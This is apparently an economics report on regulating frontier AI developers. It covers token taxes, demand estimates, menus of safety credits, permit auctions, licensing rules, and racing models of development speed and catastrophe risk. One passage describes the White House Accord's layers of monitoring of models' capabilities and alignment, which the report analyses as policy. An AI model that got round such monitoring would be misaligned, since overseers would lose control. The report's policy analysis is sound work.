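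Subsidies, which the formula sometimes recommends, can backfire. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a company building its own product, such as the coding tool Cursor. The developer may keep its fee low at first so that the customer gains experience with its model and is less likely to switch later. A subsidy for each use can make a high fee more profitable, and the developer then sometimes raises its fee by more than the subsidy, so the customer pays more than before. In other cases, a small subsidy benefits everyone in the economic model. A government would need to know the developer's pricing strategy to tell which would happen.

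### A fixed sum or a percentage when prices fall

A tax of $1 per million tokens and a 10% tax on revenue cost the same when a million tokens sell for $10, but they diverge as prices change. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, while flagship prices show almost no trend. If all three started at $10, then after three years the fixed tax would be 66% of the price of an economy model, 38% for a mid-tier model and still about 10% for a flagship. The fixed tax is therefore a poor fit for a charge aimed at frontier developers, because it would weigh most heavily on economy models.

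The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, makes a stronger version of this objection. It says token prices fell roughly 200-fold a year for two years, so a fixed tax would become confiscatory. That would be a 40,000-fold drop in total, but *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds a drop of about 1,000-fold over two years for models as capable as GPT-4. It also finds that the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant, because they moved to better models. A fixed tax would therefore weigh most on people who kept using the same quality of AI as it became cheaper.

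A fixed sum still has an advantage if the tax is meant to correct for harm. A fraudulent email does the same damage however little its tokens cost, but a percentage tax shrinks with the price. When costs fall, the right fixed tax stays the same in a competitive market but falls for a single seller. If the unit cost in the example drops from 20 to 10, the public would benefit from 10 more sales, but the seller would add only 5. With a harm of 50, the right tax therefore drops from 20 to 10.

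A percentage tax takes more of a monopolist's profit than a fixed tax per unit does. With a harm of 50 and the original cost of 20, a 50% tax on revenue and a fixed tax of 20 per unit both lead the monopolist to sell 30 units at the same price. But the percentage tax raises 1,050 instead of 600, and the monopolist's profit is 450 instead of 900. A government that also wants to redistribute money would prefer the percentage tax.

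### How little outsiders know about demand

Estimates of total AI spending differ widely. The Atlanta Fed (2026) multiplied the $2,068 per employee that US companies expected to spend in 2026 by the number of private-sector employees and got about $280 billion. The analyst Azeem Azhar, interviewed in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, put spending on generative AI everywhere outside China at $110 billion for the year to June 2026. The Atlanta Fed's figure is larger even though it covers only the US. Part of the gap must come from different definitions and dates. Neither total measures how many tokens customers bought or what they paid for them.

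Anthropic's accounts are more precise, but they don't make its demand easy to predict. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which implies about $4.7 billion in the first. A regulator that expected the same growth rate again would have forecast about $28 billion for the third quarter. That forecast would have been too high, because *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that growth slowed. The filing also left the company's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) blank. Investors were unsure too. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week after it disclosed some financial details.

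A government couldn't work out the right tax from revenue figures alone, even perfect ones, because they don't show how much customers would buy at a different price or how much one more unit would cost to supply. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, but that total doesn't separate the cost of serving another customer from other spending.

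The two available estimates of how much customers respond to prices differ by more than a factor of ten. Both use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. *State of AI* (2026) finds that a 10% lower price is associated with 0.5–0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut increases use by slightly more than 10%.

The low estimate comes from comparing different models, and better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which hides the effect of price. The high estimate is more credible because it comes from comparing the same model at different hosting companies as their prices change from day to day. But it partly measures how readily customers change hosts. If a tax raised every host's price, customers would have less reason to switch, so total use would probably fall by less. Demirer and colleagues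 also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of prices on demand from the effect of demand on prices.

The number of effective rivals is just as uncertain. Du measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares and equals 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, the equivalent of going from 2.2 equal-sized sellers to 4.8. With a harm of 30, that change would raise the right tax in the example from about 7 to about 20.

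Customers' behaviour suggests fewer rivals than that. Anthropic's new Sonnet models mostly took users from older Sonnet models. More than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others did over 90% of their work with one. In *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier study of OpenRouter, Fradkin (2025) also concluded that differences between models allow developers to keep their pricing power. On the other hand, Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the marketplace at some point in 2025, which would be unlikely if customers were very loyal. OpenRouter is only part of the market, so this evidence can't establish how many rivals a frontier developer has.

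### Learning enough to set a rate

A government should start by requiring developers to report, for each model, the tokens sold each month, the price after discounts, the type of customer and the country. List prices are not enough because they can omit discounts. The OpenRouter data, for example, leave out the discounts customers get for reusing the same text. The government should also be sceptical of what developers say about competition. The formula gives a lower tax to a company with more market power, so a developer would want to exaggerate its market power to the tax office while playing it down to the competition authority.

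Past price changes can reveal how demand responds, but the developers a frontier tax would target rarely change their prices. In Demirer and colleagues' weekly data, weighted by use, prices changed in only 0.9% of observations for closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private), compared with 10.5% for open models.

The government can gather the missing evidence by introducing the tax in one region first. Suppose Britain first charges 5% on AI sold to businesses in Scotland. Prices there rise by 4% relative to the rest of Britain, so customers bear about four-fifths of the tax. Use grows by 12% in Scotland and by 20% elsewhere. Scottish use is therefore about 7% lower than it would have been without the tax, so each 1% increase in price reduced use by about 1.7%. Without the comparison, officials would have seen use rise after the tax began and might have concluded that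 the tax had no effect.

Customers may avoid a regional tax by buying through an office in England, which would make the trial overstate the response to the tax. Phasing the tax in by product has a similar problem, since customers can switch to a product the tax doesn't cover yet. A developer might also keep one national price during a short trial and raise it only once the tax applied everywhere. The first results are therefore rough, and a longer trial in a larger region would be more reliable.

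Until it has better evidence, the government can work out a range of rates and choose the one with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose the harm is 50 and the market might behave as if it had one seller or three. The right tax is 20 with one seller and 40 with three. A tax of 32 loses at most 18 of net benefit in either case, while a tax of 20, or one of 50 to match the harm, could lose 112.5. The legislature could write the range into law and let an agency choose a rate within it.

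If the harm is 30, the right policy could be anything from a subsidy of 20 to a tax of 13.3. The safest choice is to do neither, which loses at most 50, and better data on demand would be most valuable in this case. If the harm is 70, a tax of 64 loses at most 2, so a regulator that is confident the harm is large can act without waiting for better data.

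## Offering choices that reveal a developer's costs

A regulator can learn about demand from records of customers' purchases, but it has much less evidence of what it costs a developer to make its models safer. It can still learn about these costs by offering every developer the same short list of options, called a menu, designed so that developers with different costs prefer different options. Baron and Myerson derived the best menu for a monopoly, using prices and subsidies. The same reasoning works for a levy with credits for safety work.

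### Two credits against one levy

Suppose each developer owes a levy of $100 million a year and can earn credits against it by adding units of safety. (This section's figures are illustrative, and amounts of money are in millions of dollars.) Adding $q$ units is worth $20q - q^2/2$ to the public, so the first unit is worth about 20 and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. Alder, the low-cost developer from the first section, spends 4 on each unit, and Birch spends 8. The regulator can check how many units a developer adds but not what they cost, and it considers the two costs equally likely. It wants to maximize the average value of the added safety minus the credits it grants, and gives no weight to company profit.

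The best menu has two options:

- Add 16 units and receive a credit of 96.
- Add 8 units and receive a credit of 64.

Alder spends 64 on the larger option and keeps 32. It would also keep 32 from the smaller option, so the regulator could add a dollar to the larger credit to break the tie. Birch would lose 32 on the larger option, because its 16 units would cost 128, but it breaks even on the smaller one. With the tie broken, each developer picks the option meant for it, and its choice reveals its cost.

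The public gets safety worth 192 from Alder for a credit of 96, and safety worth 128 from Birch for a credit of 64. The net values are 96 and 64, which average 80. This table compares the menu with four alternatives.

| Scheme | Alder's units and credit | Birch's units and credit | Alder's rent | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator knows each cost | 16 for 64 | 12 for 96 | 0 | 100 |
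| Best menu | 16 for 96 | 8 for 64 | 32 | 80 |
| Menu that keeps Birch at 12 units | 16 for 112 | 12 for 96 | 48 | 76 |
| One contract for both | 12 for 96 | 12 for 96 | 48 | 72 |
| One contract that only Alder accepts | 16 for 64 | none | 0 | 64 |

The regulator asks Birch for only 8 units, even though each of its first 12 is worth at least what it costs, because every unit required of Birch adds 4 to Alder's rent. Alder could claim to be Birch and do that unit for 4 less. Birch's twelfth unit is worth about as much as it costs, so dropping it loses the public almost nothing and saves 4 whenever the developer is Alder. The regulator keeps cutting until cutting another unit would lose the public as much as it saves, which happens at 8. It has no reason to cut Alder's 16 units, because Birch doesn't want that option.

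Armstrong and Sappington give a general rule for the price that a high-cost monopoly should charge. For the number of units $q_B$ required of Birch, it becomes

$$20 - q_B = 8 + 4 \times \frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi} \times (1-\alpha),$$

where $\varphi$ is the probability that a developer is like Alder and $\alpha$ is the weight the regulator gives to a dollar of profit. If three-quarters of developers are like Alder, $q_B$ falls to zero and the regulator should give up on developers like Birch. If the regulator values profit as highly as public money, $q_B$ is 12. It could then drop the menu and credit each developer with the full public value of its safety work, and Alder would choose 16 units and Birch 12 without any further instruction.

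That generous scheme looks worse once the government has to fund the credits. Jean-Jacques Laffont suggested that each dollar of tax revenue costs taxpayers in rich countries about $1.30, because taxes discourage useful activity. If the government replaces the lost levy revenue with other taxes at that cost, a regulator that values company profit fully should still ask Birch for only 8.4 units. The choice between the two views of company profit therefore matters less than it first appears.

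### Turning the menu into law

Real developers won't have just two possible costs. Baron and Myerson allow for a continuous range, and in that case the regulator can publish a schedule of credits instead of a list of options. If every cost between 4 and 8 is equally likely, the best schedule pays

$$T(q) = 12q - \frac{q^2}{4} - 16$$

for any $q$ between 8 and 16. The credit for one more unit falls from 8 to 4 along the schedule. A developer whose units cost 6 each therefore stops at 12, where one more unit would earn it 6. A legislature could write this schedule into a tax code without asking anyone about costs.

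The levy has to be large enough to cover the credits. If the levy were 80 and the government did not pay the excess in cash, Alder's larger option would be worth 80 instead of 96. Alder would keep 16 from it, compared with 32 from the smaller option, so both developers would choose the smaller option and the regulator would learn nothing from their choices. A supervisory fee of a few million dollars could not cover credits for safety work that costs hundreds of millions.

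If the government can't pay companies, it may have to use a uniform rule. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, study Baron and Myerson's problem without payments and find conditions under which the best policy is a price cap. In some cases the best policy drives out the highest-cost firms. A single minimum safety standard for every developer could also drive out the highest-cost developers.

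The regulator can learn from a developer's menu choice what safety work costs, but not whether the developer did the work. A menu therefore still depends on audits and on the regulator's promise not to use the developer's choice against it later.

### When auditors can see some of the costs

Laffont and Tirole's menu suits a regulator whose auditors can see what each safety test finally cost, but not what the developer spent to make testing cheaper. Suppose the law requires two developers, Alder and Birch, to run 12 tests each, and each test initially costs 20. Alder can cut the cost per test by $x$ if it spends $x^2/2$ on better tools, while Birch would have to spend $x^2$. A fully informed regulator would have Alder cut the cost by 12 and Birch by 6, because any further cut would cost more in tools than it would save on tests.

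If a developer is equally likely to be like Alder or Birch, the best menu pays 176 to a developer that gets its cost per test down to 8, and 208 to one that gets it down to 16. Under the first option, Alder spends 96 on tests and 72 on tools, so it keeps 8, the same as it would keep under the second. Birch spends 192 on tests and 16 on tools under the second option and breaks even, but it would lose 64 under the first.

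Birch cuts its cost by only 4 instead of the efficient 6. If the regulator insisted on 6, Alder's rent would rise from 8 to 18 and the average payment from 192 to 195. The public still gets all 12 tests from both developers, but Birch runs them less efficiently because the regulator lacks information. Armstrong and Sappington identify this as a key difference from Baron and Myerson's model, where the regulator reduces output instead. So modest audits of spending would help a safety regulator, even if they missed much of what happened inside the company.

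### Asking rivals about their costs

A regulator that sells permits for the remaining risk needs to know the industry's costs to decide how many to sell, but developers might exaggerate those costs to get more permits. *To Tell the Truth* (Kwerel, 1977) describes a way to make exaggeration expensive. Developers report what they would save with each additional permit, and the regulator sells permits until the reported saving from one more equals the harm it would cause. The regulator also promises to buy back unused permits at a price equal to the harm from the last unit of risk it allowed.

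Suppose the $L$-th unit of risk does $L$ of harm, and the $L$-th permit saves the industry $60 - L$. If developers report this saving truthfully, the regulator sells 30 permits and the price is 30. If they exaggerate the saving by 20, it sells 40 permits and promises to buy them back at 40, so nobody will sell one for less than 40. If they understate the saving by 20, it sells only 20 permits, and scarcity pushes the price up to 40. Either lie raises the industry's total spending on permits and safety work from 1,350 to 1,600.

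Kwerel's scheme fails if the government gives the permits away, because a developer with permits to spare would benefit from a higher price. It also assumes that no developer can influence the market price, which is a poor assumption when there are only a handful of frontier companies. Even if that assumption holds, truth-telling may be only one of several possible outcomes.

In 2008 Juan-Pablo Montero proposed an auction that works with any number of companies. Each company submits a sealed bid stating how many permits it would buy at each price. The regulator sells all the permits at one price and then refunds part of the money, so that each company's net payment equals the cost its permits impose on everyone else.

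Suppose two identical developers share the savings in the last example. Each buys 15 permits at 30, pays 450 and gets 75 back. If one developer had stayed out, the other would have bought 20 permits. By taking part, the first developer therefore adds 250 of harm to the public and reduces its rival's savings by 125. Its net payment of 375 is the sum of the two. A developer's bid affects this payment only through the number of permits it wins, so it gains nothing by bidding low to bring the price down.

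Montero's auction also works when developers collude, though it raises less money. If one developer bids for both and shares the permits afterwards, it still buys 30, because its payment equals the harm done by the units they cover, but the government collects 450 instead of 750. The auction assumes that the regulator knows how much harm each unit does and, like other permit schemes, it doesn't suit a danger that a single model could cause.

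### Two tracks for AI companies

In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (2026), the Harvard economist Roland Fryer argues that AI rules often fail because regulators can't observe a company's costs, motives or daily behaviour, and the company takes advantage of this. He says some companies he works with abandoned hiring algorithms that selected more on merit than people did alone, because the legal risk wasn't worth it. He doesn't name the companies in the opening of his article, so this is more an anecdote than a test of the rules. He proposes letting companies choose among regulatory tracks.

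One such menu would offer light rules to a company that gives a certified auditor full access (track A), and no inspections to a company that accepts strict liability for any harm it causes (track B). Suppose a safe developer expects to cause harm costing 10 and a risky one expects to cause harm costing 100. The audit costs the developer 5, and a developer that fails it pays a fine of 200. If the auditor wrongly fails 2% of safe developers and catches 80% of risky ones, the safe developer chooses track A, where it expects to pay 9 rather than 10. The risky developer chooses track B, where it expects to pay 100 rather than 165.

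The menu stops working if the auditor catches fewer than 47.5% of risky developers, because risky developers would then choose track A too. If the auditor wrongly fails 3% of safe developers, the safe ones choose track B, and the regulator can no longer tell the two kinds apart. A developer also has to know how risky it is to choose sensibly.

A menu can reveal which developer is risky without making it much safer, because bankruptcy limits what the developer can pay. Suppose the risky developer's expected harm of 100 comes from a 1% chance of a catastrophe that does 10,000 of harm, but the company has only 3,000. It still chooses track B, but it expects to pay only 30, so it won't spend more than 30 to remove the danger.

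### Rewarding the safer model

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a contest instead of a menu. The regulator sets a minimum safety score and rejects every model below it. It then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the safer one in each pair a reward, such as a tax credit or a faster review. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because losing developers can't recover what they spent on safety.

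Under a minimum standard alone, developers in the model do exactly what the standard requires. The contest leads them to do more. If $F(v)$ is the share of developers that value the reward at $v$ or less, a developer that values it at $v$ spends

$$vF(v) - \int_0^v F(z)\,dz$$

beyond the minimum. Suppose these values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. A developer at the top then spends an extra 5, and the average developer spends an extra 1.7. The rewards are worth 3.3 per developer on average, so only half of their value turns into safety spending. That may still be a good bargain if the reward costs the government little, but a faster review could weaken the very checks the contest is meant to reward.

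Bornstein and colleagues calculate from their model that the contest raises spending on safety by upwards of 20% and participation by upwards of 15%, compared with a minimum standard that carries no reward. They assume that developers' total values are either spread evenly or follow a bell-like distribution. The contest hardly changes participation when meeting the standard is very cheap or very expensive. Because only the contest offers an additional reward, some of the gain in participation comes simply from offering developers more. They don't test how many developers would join if the regulator spent the same money on a flat subsidy.

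The researchers also checked their formula in 100,000 simulated contests between two developers, and found that a developer did worse if it departed from the recommended spending. Their only experiment on real models tested the assumption that safer models cost more. They trained image classifiers on increasingly balanced sets of faces, and an unfairness score fell from 22.6 when minority groups made up 5% of the data to 9.4 when they made up half. This supports the assumption for one kind of fairness, but provides little evidence about the cost of preventing a model from helping with cyberattacks.

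The contest has a more basic limitation as a way to reveal hidden costs, because its design assumes that every developer pays the same amount for a given level of safety and hides only how much it values deployment and the reward. A regulator therefore couldn't use it to tell Alder from Birch. If developers' costs differed, the winner in each pair might simply be the one with cheaper safety work.

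### Rules that unsafe developers can't profit from

Under Singh and colleagues' licensing scheme, only a developer with compliant test results should expect to earn back its entry fee. In their main theorem, they identify the safety rules for which this can work perfectly.

Suppose a rule lets a service help with at most 2% of requests about biological weapons and at most 2% of requests about hacking. One model helps with 3% of the biological requests and none of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but if a developer sends each request to one of the two at random, its service helps with 1.5% of each kind and passes, though neither model has improved.

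No set of licences can keep out every model that fails this rule and still admit every developer that meets it. The mixed service's expected income from any licence is the average of what the two models would earn from it, so if neither model's expected income covers the fee, the mixed service's doesn't either. The same is true for an honest developer with a single model that helps with 1.5% of each kind of request, because its test results look the same as the mixed service's.

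According to the theorem, licences can keep out every non-compliant developer and keep every compliant one if and only if two conditions hold. Any random mixture of failing results must also fail, and results on the boundary between passing and failing must count as failing. Mathematicians call such a set of failing results closed and convex, or a credal set.

Checklists usually break the first condition, since a service fails if it misses any item and a mixture can spread its failures across several items. Singh and colleagues suggest that the regulator either treat all the mixtures as failures, which excludes some compliant developers, or replace the checklist with a weighted average. A limit of 1.4% on the average of the two rates would exclude both models above and their mixture, but it would admit a model that helps with 2.7% of biological requests and no hacking requests. This is a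 poor result if one kind of harm is much worse than the other, so a regulator worried about biological weapons would do better to inspect each model separately and ban those that fail.

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues trained two classifiers on bird photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water. One relied heavily on the backgrounds and never earned back its entry fee of 15. The other had training designed to prevent that reliance, and its licence value grew to the maximum of 250. The method can therefore separate two known models, but it would be harder to apply to frontier developers. The regulator would have to control much of what they earn from a model, and a developer might accept a loss on its licence to gain a lead in research.

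### More than one hidden trait

With two types of developer, the regulator has to prevent two possible lies, but three hidden traits that can each be high or low create eight types and 56 possible lies. The best menu can also change. In some models with several hidden traits, it has certain high-cost firms do more than they would under full information, instead of less.

A second hidden cost can help the regulator if it is higher for developers whose first hidden cost is lower. Suppose Alder's cheap units depend on a laboratory that costs 50 a year, while Birch has no laboratory. The regulator can offer a choice of 114 for 16 units, which just covers Alder's full costs, or 96 for 12 units, which just covers Birch's. Alder would lose 2 by taking Birch's option, and Birch would lose 14 by taking Alder's. Both developers therefore do the efficient amount of work, and neither earns a rent.

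Armstrong and Sappington's result implies that this works for any laboratory cost between 48 and 64. If the laboratory cost is only 20, the regulator should return to asking Birch for 8 units, and Alder keeps a rent of 12. The regulator therefore needs to know how the two costs are related, even though it can't see either. If some developers have both a cheap laboratory and cheap units, they could again profit by claiming to be like Birch.

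### Misjudging the mix of costs

The best menu depends on the share of developers that are like Alder. The regulator may not know this share, but a moderate error in estimating it reduces net value only slightly. If the true share is a quarter instead of a half, the menu from the first example gives an average net value of 72, compared with 74.7 from the best menu for that mix. If the true share is three-quarters, the menu gives 88, compared with 96 from an offer that only developers like Alder would accept.

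A regulator that doesn't know the mix of developers could choose the menu with the best guaranteed result, which keeps Birch at 12 units. That menu yields 80 from a developer like Alder and 72 from one like Birch, so its average can't fall below 72. Misjudging the highest cost is a larger danger. A developer whose units cost 9 each would reject every option in this section's first menu and pay the full levy, and the public would get no extra safety from that developer.

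### Collusion among a handful of developers

Developers can gain by coordinating before the regulator writes the menu, but not once it is fixed, because each developer's credit then depends only on its own work. If they persuade the regulator that only a quarter of them are like Alder, it will ask for 10.7 units from Birch instead of 8, and Alder's rent will rise from 32 to 42.7. A regulator should therefore rely more on engineering estimates and past spending than on what companies say in a joint consultation.

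Contests are easier to rig. Six developers could agree to do barely more than the minimum and still collect three rewards among them. One developer could break the agreement by spending slightly more than the others, but that is less tempting if they all expect to compete again. Bornstein and colleagues don't model such an agreement.

The number of rounds of communication may also matter. *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1980) classifies incentive schemes partly by how many times the planner communicates with the rest of the organisation. With only a few developers, a single round of sealed answers seems safest, because each additional round lets developers check whether the others are keeping to an agreement to collude.

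### Developers with better options abroad

So far, we have assumed that a developer that rejects the menu stays and pays the full levy. If it can leave the country instead, the menu has to offer it at least what it would gain by leaving. Bruno Jullien analysed this problem in 2000 for companies whose outside options depend on their type. In this table, only Alder can gain by leaving rather than staying and paying the full levy. If a developer's credit exceeds its levy, the government pays it the difference in cash.

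| Alder's gain from leaving | Alder's units and credit | Birch's units and credit | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 or less | 16 for 96 | 8 for 64 | 80 |
| 40 | 16 for 104 | 10 for 80 | 79 |
| 60 | 16 for 124 | 12 for 96 | 70 |
| 72 | 18 for 144 | 12 for 96 | 63 |

If Alder would gain only a little by leaving, nothing changes, because its rent already exceeds that gain. When the gain is 40, the regulator has to let Alder keep more money anyway, so it no longer benefits from holding Birch down to 8 units. When the gain is 72, Alder's credit is so large that Birch would want it too. The regulator prevents this by asking Alder for 18 units, although the last two cost more than they are worth.

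The result is worse if Birch has the good option abroad. Each dollar offered to keep Birch must also go to Alder, because Alder can still claim to be Birch. If Birch needs more than 16 to stay, the regulator in this example gets more value by letting it go and offering Alder 64 for 16 units. This calculation leaves out any harm Birch's models might do from abroad.

A larger levy can fund larger credits, but it also gives developers more reason to leave if moving lets them escape it. A levy on sales to domestic customers avoids most of this problem.

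## Allowing for competition between developers

Under a menu, each developer's credit depends only on its own work. But developers choose how fast to build by watching their rivals, because customers may go to whoever has the best model first. A levy or limit changes every developer's behavior at the same time, so it can affect the industry very differently from how it would affect one company alone.

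### A contest for one prize

Suppose $n$ developers compete for a prize worth $V$, such as a few years of leading the market. (This section's worked examples are illustrative.) Each spends $x$ on development, and its chance of winning is its share of total spending. A levy at rate $t$ raises the cost of a dollar of development to $1 + t$. If its rivals spend $S$ between them, a developer chooses $x$ to maximise

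$$V\frac{x}{x+S} - (1+t)x.$$

It stops when one more dollar of development adds only as much to its expected winnings as it costs, so $VS/(x+S)^2 = 1+t$. If the developers are all alike, $S = (n-1)x$ and each spends

$$x = \frac{V(n-1)}{n^2(1+t)}.$$

With three developers and a prize of 90, each spends 20 without a levy and 10 with a levy of 100%.

| Prize | No levy | Levy of 100% | Levy of 300% | Cap of 10 |
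|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 180 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The levy doesn't change these developers' expected profit. Each used to spend 20 on development and now spends 10 on development and 10 on the levy. Each still has a one-in-three chance of winning 90, so its expected profit is 10 with or without the levy. Much of the original spending only offset rivals' spending. This assumes that the prize stays the same when everyone builds less, which won't be true if customers pay less for weaker models.

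The levy is hard to set because the regulator doesn't know how large the prize is. Suppose it wants each developer to spend 10, believes the prize is 90 and sets a levy of 100%. If the prize is really 180, each developer will spend 20 despite the levy, and a levy of 300% would have been needed to bring that down to 10. The developers probably have a better idea of the prize, but they have a reason to understate it.

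A lump-sum fee doesn't slow the race unless it drives a developer out. A fee of 5 per developer halves expected profit, but it doesn't change what one more dollar of development costs or earns, so each of the three developers still spends 20. With a fee of 12, all three would expect a loss, so one leaves and the other two spend 22.5 each. Total spending falls from 60 to 45, but each remaining developer works faster.

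A profit tax with full deduction doesn't change spending either. A 30% tax takes 30% of the winnings and returns 30% of the spending, so the most profitable amount to spend is still 20. As with the cash-flow tax described earlier, this holds only if the losers get refunds. Without refunds, the tax would cut each developer's spending to 16.8.

A cap of 10 holds each developer's spending to 10 for any prize of at least 45. With a smaller prize, the developers would spend less than 10 anyway. This argument for a limit is separate from the one based on the slopes of costs and benefits. The developers also gain from the cap. With a prize of 90, each expects a profit of 20 with the cap and 10 without it.

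The regulator still needs a rough idea of the prize's size to enforce the cap. If two developers obey and the third secretly spends as much as it likes, it gains about 5 when the prize is 90 and 30 when the prize is 180. A penalty that deters cheating in the first case could easily fail in the second.

### When dearer compute makes models safer

The contest treats all spending as the same, but developers use compute both to improve models and to make them safe, and a levy on compute makes both more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, work out when the overall effect is good. In their model, a developer uses $X_p$ of compute to produce performance $p$ and $X_s$ to produce safety $s$, which is its odds of avoiding a disaster:

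$$p = BX_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = AX_s^{\alpha}p^{-\theta}.$$

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and $\theta$ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe. When the developers are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Suppose both exponents are 0.5 and a higher price leads every developer to halve both uses of compute. Less safety work makes disaster more likely, but weaker models make it less likely. The odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19% if $\theta$ is 1.5, because the second effect is larger, but worsen by 16% if $\theta$ is 0.5.

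A regulator therefore needs to know $\theta$ before it can expect a compute levy to improve safety, but there is little evidence about its value. Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. They cite a 2022 experiment, in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, as a case where cheaper compute might improve safety. We can learn little from that experiment about the hazards of today's frontier models.

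The regulator could avoid the problem by exempting safety research from the levy. Developers would then have a reason to cut capability research first, but also to relabel it as safety research.

### How racing changes the speed of development

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines a contest with a danger that all developers share. Gan reuses the model from his work on risk ceilings and calls the period until AI outperforms top experts the takeoff. Each of three developers chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research and keeps 5% for safety. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all three. Otherwise, one wins a prize worth half the value at stake in the industry. A year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

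A developer in this race compares the danger it removes by taking another month with the expected value it loses. Let $m$ be the reduction in the industry's total hazard if all three developers take a month longer. A developer that slows down alone removes only $m/3$. It loses 0.25% of its expected value because its profits arrive later, and another 2.5% because its rivals are now more likely to win the prize. It therefore accepts the delay only if $m/3$ is at least 2.75%, so $m$ must be at least 8.25%. If a common rule slows all three equally, the hazard falls by the full $m$ and no developer's chance of winning changes. The delay is then worthwhile if $m$ is at least 0.25%, which is 1/33 of the threshold for a developer slowing down alone.

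The gap between these hurdles comes from the contest for the prize and from the hazard externality, where each developer ignores most of the harm its speed does to the others. This table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both of these forces.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
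| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, removing the contest then closes only 39% of the gap, so the contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to its gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%.

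These inputs are scenarios, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% are again the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to match. The model therefore shows how strong a contest would have to be to explain such a race, but it doesn't show that real companies are in one.

The model's result of 69 months depends on some assumptions that favour waiting. It assumes that half of the usual progress in safety needs no dedicated compute, so AI models become safer even if developers do little but wait. If time brought no safety progress, neither racing developers nor a common rule would slow development. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, spending 50% on capability research is never the best choice for every developer, however strong the competition. The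 surveys of AI researchers mentioned earlier give lower figures.

The outcome also depends heavily on how much customers reward an early lead. Racing developers devote only 8% of their compute to capability research if the contest is half as decisive, but 95%, which is all the compute not reserved for safety, if it is twice as decisive. A regulator that tried to correct the race with a tax would face the same problem as in the simple contest, where the right rate depends on an unknown prize.

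One developer's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If one developer cuts its capability research to the common rule's 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. A voluntary promise by all three developers would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

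### What the White House Accord leaves out

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US president. According to Gan, they committed to four layers of control: systems that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those systems, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and contains no terms on the speed of development.

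In Gan's model, the accord therefore leaves speed unchanged, because each developer still chooses its own share of capability research and gains as much as before from arriving early. Making the four layers law would bind developers to them, but developers would still choose their own speed.

The audits could still reduce risk if they led to more safety work. If they made every developer put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 53.6%, but developers would also raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety work would reduce the risk to 4.1%. The increase in capability research is probably exaggerated, because it leaves no compute for customers. Gan's model omits customer revenue, which real developers need to pay for their chips.

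A government could prevent this response by fixing the share of compute that goes to capability research and taking the extra compute for safety from what would otherwise serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies this rule for a single regulated developer. Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. The rule would be difficult to enforce. Cloud providers can tell training from customer use, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and some safety research also makes models more capable.

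The accord also doesn't require the companies to publish their audit results. This could matter a lot, because companies may be willing to slow down if they can see that their rivals are doing the same.

### When companies slow down by themselves

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask when two companies would stop without such an agreement.

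Each company in the model keeps developing more advanced technology until it stops for good. This development adds to the danger of a disaster that would end both companies' profits, but using existing technology does not. Each company compares how quickly further development raises its profits with how quickly the danger grows.

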